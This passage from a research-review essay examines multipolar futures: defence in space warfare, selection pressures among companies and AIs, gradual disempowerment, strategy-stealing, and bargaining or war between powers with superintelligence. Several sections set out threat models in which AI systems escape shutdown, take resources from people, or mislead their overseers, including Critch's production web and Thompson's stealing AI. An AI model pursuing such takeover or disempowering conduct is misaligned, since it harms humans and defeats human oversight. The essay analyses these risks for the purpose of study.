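fatal collisions. At ten expected collisions, rivals would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance that one succeeded. Moorhouse says this would take about 6,000 tons of pellets, but the formula gives about 59,000 tonnes, and the difference looks like a slip in converting kilograms. The larger figure is roughly 30 times the payload that the whole world launched in 2024. It would cost about $60 billion at $1,000 a kilogram. In practice the attacker might need 10 to 1,000 times more, because the pellets would not all be the ideal size and not every hit would be fatal. Shielding would raise the amount again.

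Politics would also make the plan harder. Launch sites are hard to hide and easy to sabotage. Rivals could rush their own craft into space before the debris spread, and those craft would only have to delay the leader. A power strong enough to hold off everyone else could probably dominate them on Earth instead. Moorhouse also considers debris launched from the Moon, which would take less energy, but it would need months to settle into low orbit, and most loose material would never get there. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, a shorter version of the work, allows that a powerful first mover might have better ways to block launches.

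### The cost of reaching everything else

Nearly all the resources within reach lie outside the solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how much energy it would take to send self-copying machines to every galaxy that a probe could still reach before the expansion of the universe carries it away. A probe of mass *m* and speed *v* has a kinetic energy of

(*γ* − 1)*mc*<sup>2</sup>, where *γ* = 1 / √(1 − *v*<sup>2</sup>/*c*<sup>2</sup>)

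and *c* is the speed of light. For a 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light, this comes to 4.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules. Two probes for each of 116 million galaxies need about 1.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> joules. If the solar swarm captures a third of the Sun's energy and the launchers waste half of that, the job takes half an hour.

Most of each probe's mass is fuel for braking, so the result depends on the engine. It depends even more on the replicator, the part that arrives and starts building.

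| Braking engine | Speed (% of light speed) | Galaxies targeted | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |
| Fission | 50 | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Antimatter | 99 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| Fusion | 80 | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |

The probe without an engine relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it down, which works best for the most distant galaxies.

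Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg defend the figure by pointing out that the smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and each can grow into a large tree that makes more acorns. The 500-tonne figure comes from a detailed 1980 design with much more cautious assumptions. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their fission engine the least conservative part of the calculation. They also accept that dust inside the Milky Way might rule out launching straight from the Sun, in which case the probes would need a few staging posts outside the galaxy.

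Even 11,400 years is very short on a cosmic scale, but the delay would matter greatly to rivals. A leader that needed six hours could launch everything before anyone reacted, while one that needed the Sun's whole output for thousands of years could not. However, a leader would not have to aim at every galaxy, and reaching nearby stars would take far less energy.

A probe that launches later can still arrive first if it is faster. A probe travelling at half the speed of light takes 2,000 years to reach a star 1,000 light years away. A rival's probe at 99 percent of light speed takes 1,010 years, so it would arrive first even if it left 900 years later. A short head start over a faster rival is therefore enough only for the nearest stars, because the time the faster probe saves grows with distance.

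### Whether a star system is easy to defend

These claims would last only if their owners could defend them. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until new weapons overcame them. The claims would become permanent only if defence kept its advantage up to technological maturity and beyond.

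Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, makes the most detailed case that defenders would mostly have the advantage in a space war. Millidge is an AI researcher and stresses that he is not a physicist. He imagines a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, where both sides have mature technology and neither can exceed the speed of light.

An attacker's laser beam would arrive without warning, because nothing travels faster than light. A beam of 10<sup>35</sup> watts could deliver enough energy to pull Earth apart in about a millisecond. But the attacker sees only where the target was when its light set out, and the beam then takes just as long to get there. Missiles can steer as they approach, but they are slower than light, so the defender may see them coming. The defender can also deflect a missile instead of destroying it. A sideways push of one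 metre per second a year before impact moves it more than 30,000 kilometres off course, and it has limited fuel to correct the error. Invasion ships do worst because they have to brake, which points their exhaust at the defender and makes surprise harder.

All of this depends on distance. The table assumes that the target changes its speed by one metre per second just after the attacker's latest view of it, and that the defender sees a missile leave at 90 percent of light speed. The figures do not include the effects of gravity.

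| Distance | Age of aiming information when the beam arrives | How far the target has moved | Warning of a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Sun | 17 minutes | 1 km | 55 seconds |
| The Sun to the nearest star | 8.5 years | 270,000 km | 6 months |
| The Milky Way to Andromeda | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 280,000 years |

A defender around another star has a real advantage, but a much smaller one than a defender in another galaxy has. Most of that advantage disappears within the solar system.

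Millidge underestimates how wide a laser array would have to be to attack another galaxy. He says that arrays thousands of kilometres wide could focus on a spot a few hundred kilometres across there. He also says that a telescope would have to be 100 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun to make out one kilometre at that range, which is about right. By the same optics, the laser array would have to be tens of millions of kilometres wide. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online review, also objects to his optics but accepts that his conclusion may still hold. The correction strengthens his argument, because it means the attacker's best weapon would be harder to build than he assumed.

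A more serious objection is that defending safely sacrifices some efficiency. Lasers can easily hit a swarm of collectors around a star, because stars move predictably for millions of years. Millidge's safe defender therefore spreads its people and industry across billions of habitats on random courses, and treats anything near a star as expendable. A power that builds the most productive swarm it can may be the easiest to ruin, and ruining a rival changes the powers' shares of resources even if nobody conquers anything.

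Millidge allows for other exceptions, such as an attacker that hates its enemy enough to fight at a loss, or a defender that has not had time to prepare. Rob Wiblin, who retells the argument for 80,000 Hours, adds that an attacker might slip self-copying machines into the defender's galaxy and build an army there. He concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it, but that a civilisation gathered around one star is extremely vulnerable.

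Any race between states would begin in orbit around Earth, and analysts of present-day space forces disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage there. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that better weapons, mobility and surveillance favour the attacker. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance towards defence. Analysts also disagree about the longer term. Torres argues in Nautilus that settling space could make human annihilation more likely, while a reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls that picture largely flawed.

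The speed of light and the emptiness of space are physical facts that give defenders an advantage. Shares of space resources can be permanent only if no future weapon cancels that advantage, which is conjecture.

### How the first division would last

If defence beats offence, the way the powers first divide the stars matters a great deal. MacAskill considers three procedures. Under "finders keepers", the division reflects who is most powerful when settlement begins. An auction favours whoever is richest when it is held. An agreed formula could be fairer, but any mistake in it would last as long as the shares. Owners might later trade star systems or give them away, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first.

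The three-power example shows how much timing matters. Suppose A grows from 45 to 90 percent of world output over ten years. If the powers agree on shares at the start, B and C might keep 55 percent of the stars between them. If settlement begins ten years later under finders keepers, they might get 10 percent. The world stays multipolar in both cases, in the sense that several powers hold secure territory, even though B and C end up with much less in the second.

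### What an open race does to the settlers

A first-come rule for ownership also affects how settlers behave. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of colonists who send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars. Each colony grows and launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land owns it, and he ignores differences in how hard oases are to defend. If colonies have varied aims and are free to pursue them, the colonies at the front of the wave are eventually those that move outward fastest.

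Let *R* be the resources that a colony gathers before launch, *C* the cost of each seed, and *A* the number of seeds that must leave for one to survive the trip. The colony can then expect

*R* / (*CA*)

successors. At the front, this number falls to 1. If it were higher, some colonists could launch a little earlier or travel a little farther, still replace themselves, and pull ahead of everyone else. So if one seed in 1,000 survives, a colony at the front spends everything it has on 1,000 seeds and leaves a single successor.

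Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy fuel and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who would rather stay and build something lasting fall behind. Those who fall behind by accident still have their ancestors' values, so they hurry to catch up. Most of the settled universe goes to people who care mainly about settling more of it, even though no power has won.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that colonization could reach every available star in two or three stages instead of spreading from star to star, because a coasting probe needs hardly any more energy to reach a distant galaxy than a near one. That may be too few generations for Hanson's selection effect, which needs many. Hanson's argument is also weaker if probes take little energy to launch, because a power could claim its stars with a few hours of energy and use the rest for whatever it valued. The pressure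 to burn resources on speed would be much stronger with 500-tonne replicators.

If colonists can defend what they hold, those who stay put lose the frontier but keep their own stars. Hanson says his model leaves out, among other things, property rights, coordination among colonies, and slower waves of settlers with different values. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he writes that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

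### What the law says about claims

The main existing attempt at coordination is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It forbids states to appropriate any part of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It also makes states responsible for what their companies do there, but it leaves unclear whether a company may own what it extracts. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) notes that nobody is sure which private uses would break the treaty, and that the United States takes a very permissive view of private extraction.

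Uncertainty about what the Outer Space Treaty allows matters little while companies only want samples or ice, but it would matter a great deal if one of them wanted to turn Mercury into solar collectors. The company could say that it was using the planet without claiming sovereignty over it, even though no planet would be left for other powers to use. A state can also leave the treaty on a year's notice, and no international force exists to stop a state that breaks it.

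MacAskill suggests several ways to delay or limit claims:

- Treaties could ban the ownership of certain kinds or quantities of space resources, or require approval from many countries first.
- The limits could take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins, or when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's.
- New space laws could make travel beyond the solar system depend on international agreement, or allow it only for verified scientific purposes.

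He thinks the last kind of clause might meet little resistance today, because governments think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years. For the same reason, it is hard to get them to discuss the larger proposals at all.

MacAskill also favours agreements that expire unless the parties renew them. The countries that founded Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements and negotiated permanent ones later, which helped to bring in countries other than the United States. If A's share of world output doubled during a temporary ban on claims, however, A would have a strong reason to let the ban lapse and start the race with its larger share. Intelsat's members did not face this risk. B and C would do better to insist that the agreement also set out how resources will be divided when the ban ends.

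## Selection arguments: whether competition itself decides what survives

In Hanson's model of the space frontier, the colonies at the front end up spending everything on moving outward, even though none has defeated the others. According to similar arguments about companies, states and AI systems on Earth, competition gradually removes those that spend much on anything but competing. If so, rivalry among several powers could determine what the future is like even while who owns it remains undecided.

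In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture, which competitive pressure brought about without anyone deciding that humanity should take up farming.

### Minds that give up everything except work

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines people who have uploaded their minds to computers. An upload could hand over some of its thinking, such as arithmetic, to a standard module that does it better. If modules keep improving, uploads that replace more of themselves earn more and make more copies. The process might continue until a rich and complex economy contains no conscious beings.

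In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but lose their leisure. Humans may have evolved a taste for art, humour and games partly because these show off a healthy brain. If employers could inspect a mind directly, such displays would only waste time, and minds that worked without pause would multiply faster. Bostrom concludes that the only remedy may be a worldwide policy that changes which traits help minds multiply, and that such a policy might require a singleton.

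Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a similar economy in detail. Its workers are "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. A firm can copy a good worker for the price of the hardware that runs it. As long as wages exceed that price, somebody gains by making another copy, so wages fall until they barely cover the hardware. Ems who ask for more find no work, and most ems are copies of the few hundred people whose emulations are most productive.

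Hanson views this world more favourably than Bostrom views his. Ems are still recognisably human and have friends, jokes and love affairs. Most people in history lived near subsistence too, and Hanson thinks most of them found life worth living. The two disagree partly because they consider selection among different kinds of minds. Selection among copies of human minds may preserve much that people value, whereas an AI designed from scratch might have none of it to begin with. Hanson also expects the age of ems to last only one or two calendar years before something else replaces it, so it would not be a lock-in.

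### How quickly thrift wins

Suppose two groups start with equal capital and both earn 10 percent a year on it. The first reinvests 95 percent of its income and the second reinvests 80 percent, so their capital grows by 9.5 and 8 percent a year. After *t* years, the first group has

(1.095 / 1.08)<sup>*t*</sup>

times as much capital as the second. The second group's share falls from half to 20 percent after a century and 6 percent after two. It drops below 1 percent after 334 years. If the return were 100 percent a year, that would take only 58 years.

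The second group never becomes poorer in this example, and by year 334 it has about 146 billion times its original capital. If the two groups began as today's world economy and their energy use grew in proportion to their capital from about 20 terawatts, they would need nearly two fifths of the Sun's output by then. Higher returns speed up the process but do not reduce the growth it requires. Growth may therefore stop before selection by thrift is complete, after which saving more no longer raises anybody's share.

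Smaller differences matter much less. A group that reinvests 95 percent when the average is 99 percent loses only about 30 percent of its share while the economy grows 10,000-fold. A group can also change how much it reinvests. If the second group raises its rate to 95 percent after a century, it keeps the 20 percent it has left.

Selection is faster if the leader can take what the others own. After 34 years, the first group is already 1.6 times as rich as the second, which might be enough to win a war. The simple calculation also assumes both groups can buy what they need. If they bid for the same land or energy, prices could rise beyond what the poorer group can pay long before its share falls to 1 percent.

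### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes a world in which selection acts on companies, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. No single person or machine causes the disaster. The main version goes as follows:

1. Competing software firms sell tools that study a company's finances and staff and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the tools can do almost all of their work.
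2. Companies that automate their decisions negotiate faster and close more deals. Others have to follow or fall behind.
3. Largely automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One of them develops a tool that writes software, including upgrades to the management tool. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous payments.
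5. The companies stop using human-run banks because these are too slow, and regulators lose the records that would let them follow the money. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court.
6. People eventually agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and supply basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. Production uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans die out.

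Critch then describes versions in which engineers lose their jobs before managers, banks automate instead of being bypassed, or governments demand detailed reports and lose business to countries that don't require them. All of them end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to play out whichever agents carry it out. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different people may take turns leading, and if one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

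If the production web works like this, regulators could shut down or correct one company and another would take its place. Critch therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as giving individual AI systems better goals. Such processes can also be beneficial, and Critch supports a proposal for market-like competition among providers of AI regulation.

In a faster version, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency dominate the economy within about a year. Three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid a war, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own. Selection has removed humans from power, but three rivals remain, and their division of territory could last.

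In the comments on Critch's post, several readers objected that companies with aligned AI would still serve their owners. Such a company would also automate, trade at high speed and invest heavily, but its proceeds would go to shareholders. Because shareholders need oxygen, the company's AI would work hard to secure some if it ran short. Critch replied that boards under pressure would tell their automated chief executives to consult them less often. Each board would want the others to stop, but they would fail to reach a deal. One critic answered that an AI is misaligned if it keeps its board content while leading the board towards death.

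Another reader pointed out that the United States, its main allies and China produce about 40 percent of the world's economic output, and that their governments already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction. With honest AI advisers, these governments would learn of the danger and could force a slowdown. These replies don't challenge the first four steps of the argument, but they make the last two much harder to believe. Competition explains why companies automate, but not why their owners would stop receiving what the companies make. That would require badly aligned AI, or a failure to bargain even when everyone's life is at stake.

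### Natural selection among AI systems

Selection among AI systems might also weaken the owners' control. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, including artificial ones. Species that are selfish towards other species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones, so the most successful AIs may be those that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

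*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, uses "selfish" in a special sense, for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps engineers build more intelligent but less understandable successors counts as selfish because it reduces human control, even if the engineers are delighted with it. This definition makes the argument easier to accept, since the AI does not need any wish to survive, but it also means that we can infer little about how an AI would treat people from its being called selfish.

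*The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the EA Forum, replies that the danger depends on whether an AI evolved by natural selection. Fierce competition tends to make animals evolve to be selfish and aggressive, and people may wrongly expect the same of machines. Developers can choose an AI's traits much as breeders choose a dog's, and dogs that bite their owners usually leave fewer descendants. The comparison is reassuring only if developers can see the traits they are choosing and can afford to reject a profitable system with bad ones.

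Competition can also produce cooperation. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, cites multicellular organisms and human societies, in which formerly separate competitors work together. This cooperation may not help outsiders. A wolf's cells cooperate well, but that does not make the wolf safer for sheep. Similarly, AIs that cooperated closely with one another might compete more effectively against humans. Tomasik leaves open whether Darwinian competition or a unified government will decide the future, and doubts that ending large-scale competition would end suffering.

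### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control even if AI never makes a sudden leap and no AI plots to seize power. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human labour and cooperation. The paper suggests that this dependence, though less visible than voting and consumer choice, may be a more important source of human influence.

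In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. Companies make coffee because people want it and can earn the money to buy it. If AI takes over the work, less money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. A company that insists on human oversight may also become too slow to compete.

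States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them, and revenue from AI could have the same effect. Automated police would not refuse orders to fire on a crowd. A government that kept humans in these jobs might fall behind rival states that did not, so competition between states could leave citizens with less power over their own governments.

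Culture has also depended on people. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful a successful belief can be. This limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1.

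Using one of these systems to repair another can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can buy things again, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Meanwhile, companies can use their wealth to influence the state and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative form, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, like the second group in the savings example. In the absolute form, AI outbids people for land, energy and materials until they can no longer meet their basic needs. The relative form seems considerably easier to reach. It leads to the absolute form only if people lose their property, their property loses its value, or the government stops protecting them.

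The argument assumes that those who resist automation "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". How soon depends on how much resistance weakens them. If human oversight reduced a country's growth from 9.5 to 8 percent a year, a rival that started with an equal economy and kept growing at 9.5 percent would need more than three centuries to reduce the country's share of their combined economy to 1 percent. If oversight slowed its army's decisions from seconds to hours, the country might be defeated sooner. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An interruption would give people time to protect their influence while states and companies still needed them.

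### Copying a rival's way of growing

A group that wants a good future can also reinvest 95 percent of its income and decide later how to use the proceeds. In the savings example, after 101 years the first group spends more on its own ends than the second, because 5 percent of its income is by then more than 20 percent of the second group's.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) generalises this idea. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can decide how to use later. Suppose A's AI has the goal of filling the universe with paperclips and B's AI serves B's citizens. Both AIs build factories, defend them and launch probes. They differ only at the end, when A's AI makes paperclips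 and B's makes whatever the citizens want, so B can keep its share.

The name comes from a proof about certain games. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then copy it. Both would then win, which is impossible. The proof works only if the extra move never hurts. Competition for the future is much less symmetrical than this, and the assumption can fail in several ways. Joe Carlsmith describes most of the following in a 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, and others come from Christiano's discussion with readers:

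- Aligning AI is expensive or difficult, so only actors who don't care about alignment can use the most powerful systems.
- The rival values growth for its own sake and will burn resources that others want to keep.
- Winning requires lies, cruelty or tyranny, which the better actor refuses to use.
- The actor has to protect fragile human bodies, while its rival has nothing comparable to defend.
- The rival saves effort by letting its values drift.
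- Some values are easier to spread by persuasion than others.
- People care too little about the distant future, or give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time.
- Reflection takes time, and a less careful rival claims resources first.

Wei Dai sees a deeper tension in Christiano's approach. An AI that defers to its user will go along with the user's mistakes and may be unable to use a strategy too subtle for the user to understand. Unaligned AIs could exploit both weaknesses. Christiano answers that the user need not choose the strategy. The user could tell the AI to make money and keep the money under the user's control, and let the AI work out how. This helps only if the AI can tell what the user would want after careful thought, and Dai and others in the discussion found Christiano's account of this confusing.

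### Whether good values can compete

Carlsmith separates the work people do from the values that direct it. A parent can hire a guard to protect a child, and the guard's strength then serves the parent's values. Carlsmith expects human labour to be hopelessly uncompetitive with AI in the long run, but human values could still compete if AI worked to promote them. This partly answers Kulveit and colleagues, since people might lose their jobs without losing their influence.

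Two problems would remain even if alignment required no sacrifice. One is waste that all the competitors regret, such as an arms race. They would all gain from an agreement to stop, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology for making commitments will help. The other is competition with actors that like the waste, which Carlsmith calls "locusts". A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. A paperclip maximiser would agree to a slower race because it wants some matter left for paperclips, but a locust would gain nothing from such a deal.

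A commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that defence will dominate in space, and estimates that unrestrained locusts would destroy only about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. If whoever reaches a galaxy first can hold it with few resources, locusts get only the places they reach first. The commenter warns that a race to launch probes could still disadvantage anyone who stops to think.

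Carlsmith admits that it is a little like cheating to imagine the rival that would be hardest to bargain with. Nobody knows whether competition would produce a true locust, although selection might push other values in that direction. A world of locusts might still have some value, because they would need to be highly intelligent to compete, and intelligence might bring consciousness. But Carlsmith finds it plausible that unrestrained competition would be very bad, so he thinks the best futures probably require limits on it, at least for locust-like values. Those limits could also lead to tyranny or stagnation.

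### When competition closes the future

Competition leaves the future open as long as the traits needed to win keep changing with circumstances. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. If A's way of life outcompetes B's, B's outcompetes C's and C's outcompetes A's, none of them has to win permanently. New inventions also change which ways of life succeed, at least until technological maturity. And if keeping one's values is only a slight competitive disadvantage, growth may reach its limits before selection has eliminated many values.

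Long-run outcomes are more likely to become fixed if one strategy succeeds almost everywhere and its users can take resources from everyone else. Digital copying could make this more likely, because a successful AI can pass on its goals exactly, with fewer of the accidental variations that let animals and cultures try something new.

Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could stop competitive pressure, and finds it hard to see what else could. But each of these could also produce lock-in. A world of several powers may therefore be able to escape selection only by accepting another possible source of lock-in.

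Whether selection counts as lock-in depends on what was likely beforehand. Suppose a well-informed observer gives A, B and C an even chance of agreeing to restrain competition. Then each launches self-copying probes that nobody can recall, and the observer becomes 95 percent sure that only values favouring rapid expansion will survive. The launches have locked in a narrower range of values, even if nobody can predict which power will hold the most territory. If the observer had been 95 percent sure all along, the result would be just as lasting, but no event would have locked it in. It also would not count as path dependence in MacAskill's sense, because things could not easily have gone otherwise.

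Selection that never reaches a stable outcome counts as lock-in only if some important feature stops changing while the rest continues to evolve. Human influence could be such a feature. If people lost it and could never regain it, the loss would meet the definition of lock-in even if the AIs that replaced them kept competing and changing for millions of years.

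## Bargaining theory: whether rival powers restrain one another

Competition can also protect people, because a power that treats them badly may lose them to a rival. Economists have long used this idea to explain why some rulers take less from their subjects than they could. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) applies it to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare but wants something people produce, such as zinc. If governments can punish theft for less than the theft would cost them, the AI pays for its zinc. Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish.

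### Why a superintelligence might not take everything

In one version of the model, several equally strong AIs each control a territory. In every period, the local AI can buy the zinc, steal all of it or skim off a part. If it steals, people move some of their production to a rival's territory for good. The AI's payoffs rank as follows:

*S* > *T* > *s* > *E*

Here *S* is what it gets from stealing everything once, *T* is what it gets from skimming, *s* is what it gets in each period after people have left, and *E* is what it gets from buying. It never buys, because taking is always cheaper. It skims instead of stealing if

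*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where *δ* measures its patience on a scale from 0 to 1. With *S* at 100, *T* at 60 and *s* at 20, it skims if *δ* is at least 0.5. An AI with a *δ* of 0.9 values endless skimming at 600 and theft at only 280.

A monopolist AI faces the same inequality. People cannot leave, but once they have lost everything, they have little reason to produce more than they need. The AI's income falls after a theft here too, so a patient monopolist taxes people instead. It might even commit to a fixed tax rate to encourage them to invest.

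Competition therefore helps people in this model mainly by limiting how much an AI can skim before they leave. If better offers from rivals push *T* down from 60 to 40, people keep more under a patient AI. But an impatient AI then has more reason to steal, and the patience needed to prevent stealing rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

In Thompson's bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same people's output. People respond by producing only what they need to live, which leaves almost nothing to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance, and it does so if

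*β* ≥ *I* / *E*,

where *I* is what it gets by ignoring people and *β* is its patience between payment and delivery. If *I* is 30 and *E* is 50, it pays when *β* is at least 0.6. Otherwise, it leaves people at subsistence.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot punish the AI, people cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. A digital mind that can restore itself from backups might be very patient. Some safety researchers want to build AIs that care only about the short term, hoping these will seek less power. But in Thompson's model, this could make a powerful AI more likely to steal.

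The number of AIs may matter less here than how secure their claims are. An AI with a settled territory has a reason to keep its population productive, but AIs that fight over the same population do not, because one may take whatever another leaves.

### Whether people would have anything to sell

The model applies only if people can produce something the AI wants. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that even if the AI is better at making zinc, its computing power may be worth more on harder problems, such as interstellar engineering. This argument holds only while computing power is scarce. An AI that can build simple mining machines with few resources gives up very little by using them instead of relying on people.

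People also use resources that the AI could use itself. Suppose a miner produces one tonne of zinc a year, and the energy that supports the miner could instead power a machine that produces five. An AI that can take the energy loses four tonnes a year by leaving it to the miner. Patience does not protect the miner here, because a patient AI cares about the loss in every future year.

Leaving does not protect natural resources either, because farmland and mines, unlike programmers, cannot move from A's territory to B's. An AI that mainly wants land loses nothing when the owners flee. The owners can threaten to withhold next year's zinc, but they cannot withhold the land because it already exists.

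Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people only as a side effect, for example through pollution. People might pay it to stop, and they would have more reason to pay as the harm grew, but that would not give them anything of value to offer the AI. The optimistic case is therefore most convincing while AI depends on human work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to disappear.

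### One power or several

Rivalry might also limit mistakes and tyranny. In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Duettmann argues that those who think a single controlling organisation would be safer overlook many of its dangers. It could impose values that much of the world rejects, or stagnate as large institutions often do. Total power would attract ruthless people to its top jobs. One accident or theft could affect everything, and a single organisation would probably test its AI for deception less thoroughly than many independent ones. Rivals who expected it to take over might attack first.

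Duettmann acknowledges that having several powers also carries serious dangers. More actors would have AI-designed biological and cyber weapons, any of them might attempt a takeover, and all of them could get stuck in an outcome that nobody wants. Duettmann argues only that several powers might be safer and that this possibility deserves more attention.

Whether several powers are safer than one depends on how far one bad power's harm can spread. If a single power rules and has a 30 percent chance of adopting terrible values, the whole future has the same chance of being terrible. With three equal powers and independent risks of 30 percent, the chance that all three turn out terrible is less than 3 percent, but the chance that at least one does is 66 percent. Three powers are therefore safer than one if each can ruin only its own share of the world, but much more dangerous if any one of them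 can ruin everything.

### Trade and threats between value systems

Powers with different values may be able to give one another most of what they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives an example in which most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, both would get nearly everything they wanted. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might also share a society with plenty of both.

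The gains from bargaining shrink when two groups both want as many resources as possible for incompatible uses. Worshippers of two different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Wealth could make this problem more common. *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill's collection of essays, notes that people today might be content with goods they need only in limited amounts. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be ones that always require more resources. An early settlement could therefore satisfy more values than a late one, even though the parties would have less time to work out what they want.

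Differences in values also make extortion possible. If B cares about animals and A does not, A can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless B hands over resources. Even if B gives in and no animal suffers, B is worse off than if A had never existed. People with good values may be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion.

Executed threats could do far more damage. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count for 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. If it counts 10 times as much, and executed threats turn 5 percent of all resources into suffering while the other 95 percent create happiness just as efficiently, the future loses more than half its value. If about 9 percent of resources go to suffering instead, the future's total value falls to zero.

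Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that threats could make a world of bargaining powers "worse than extinction". They have not studied the problem in depth, and there is little public writing on it, partly because learning about such threats can make them more likely.

### Why rational rivals might fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so rational rivals should prefer a deal. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why they might fail to reach one, and Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the theory to superintelligence.

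Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 100, of which 10 become available over the next decade and 90 afterwards. If they fight now, A has a 70 percent chance of taking everything, and each side loses 10 in the war. A can therefore expect 60 from war and B 20. Both would prefer any division that gives A between 60 and 80 to war.

But B is about to build a superintelligence that will cut A's chance of winning a war to 10 percent. After ten years, B could expect 71 of the remaining 90 from a war, so it would accept no less in a deal, leaving A at most 19. Even if B let A have everything in the first decade, A would get at most 29 in total.

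| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 60 | 20 |
| A 70–30 split that B honours | 70 | 30 |
| Peace now, on the best terms A can expect later | 29 | 71 |

B would promise A 70 to avoid a war now, but B cannot commit to keeping that promise. Because of this commitment problem, A attacks even though both sides know of a better outcome.

A would not attack if war were destructive enough. If each side's losses from war were 26 instead of 10, for example, A would do slightly better by waiting. Nuclear weapons deter attacks in this way. But if superintelligence let B win a later war without any losses, B could demand even more, and A would wait only if its losses from a war now were at least 51.

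Doubt about whether the technology will shift the balance of power also makes war less likely. A could get up to 83 by waiting if the balance stayed the same, so it would attack only if it thought the shift was more than about 43 percent likely.

Rivals can also fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. If A puts its chance of victory at 70 percent and B puts A's chance at 40, A demands at least 60 and B demands at least 50. No division of 100 satisfies both, even if power does not shift. Each side could share what it knows, but it has a reason to exaggerate its strength. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same planes over military parades twice to make its air force look bigger.

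AI may make such disagreements more common because, as Delaney notes, a rival's algorithms are much harder to observe than its weapons or data centres. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces.

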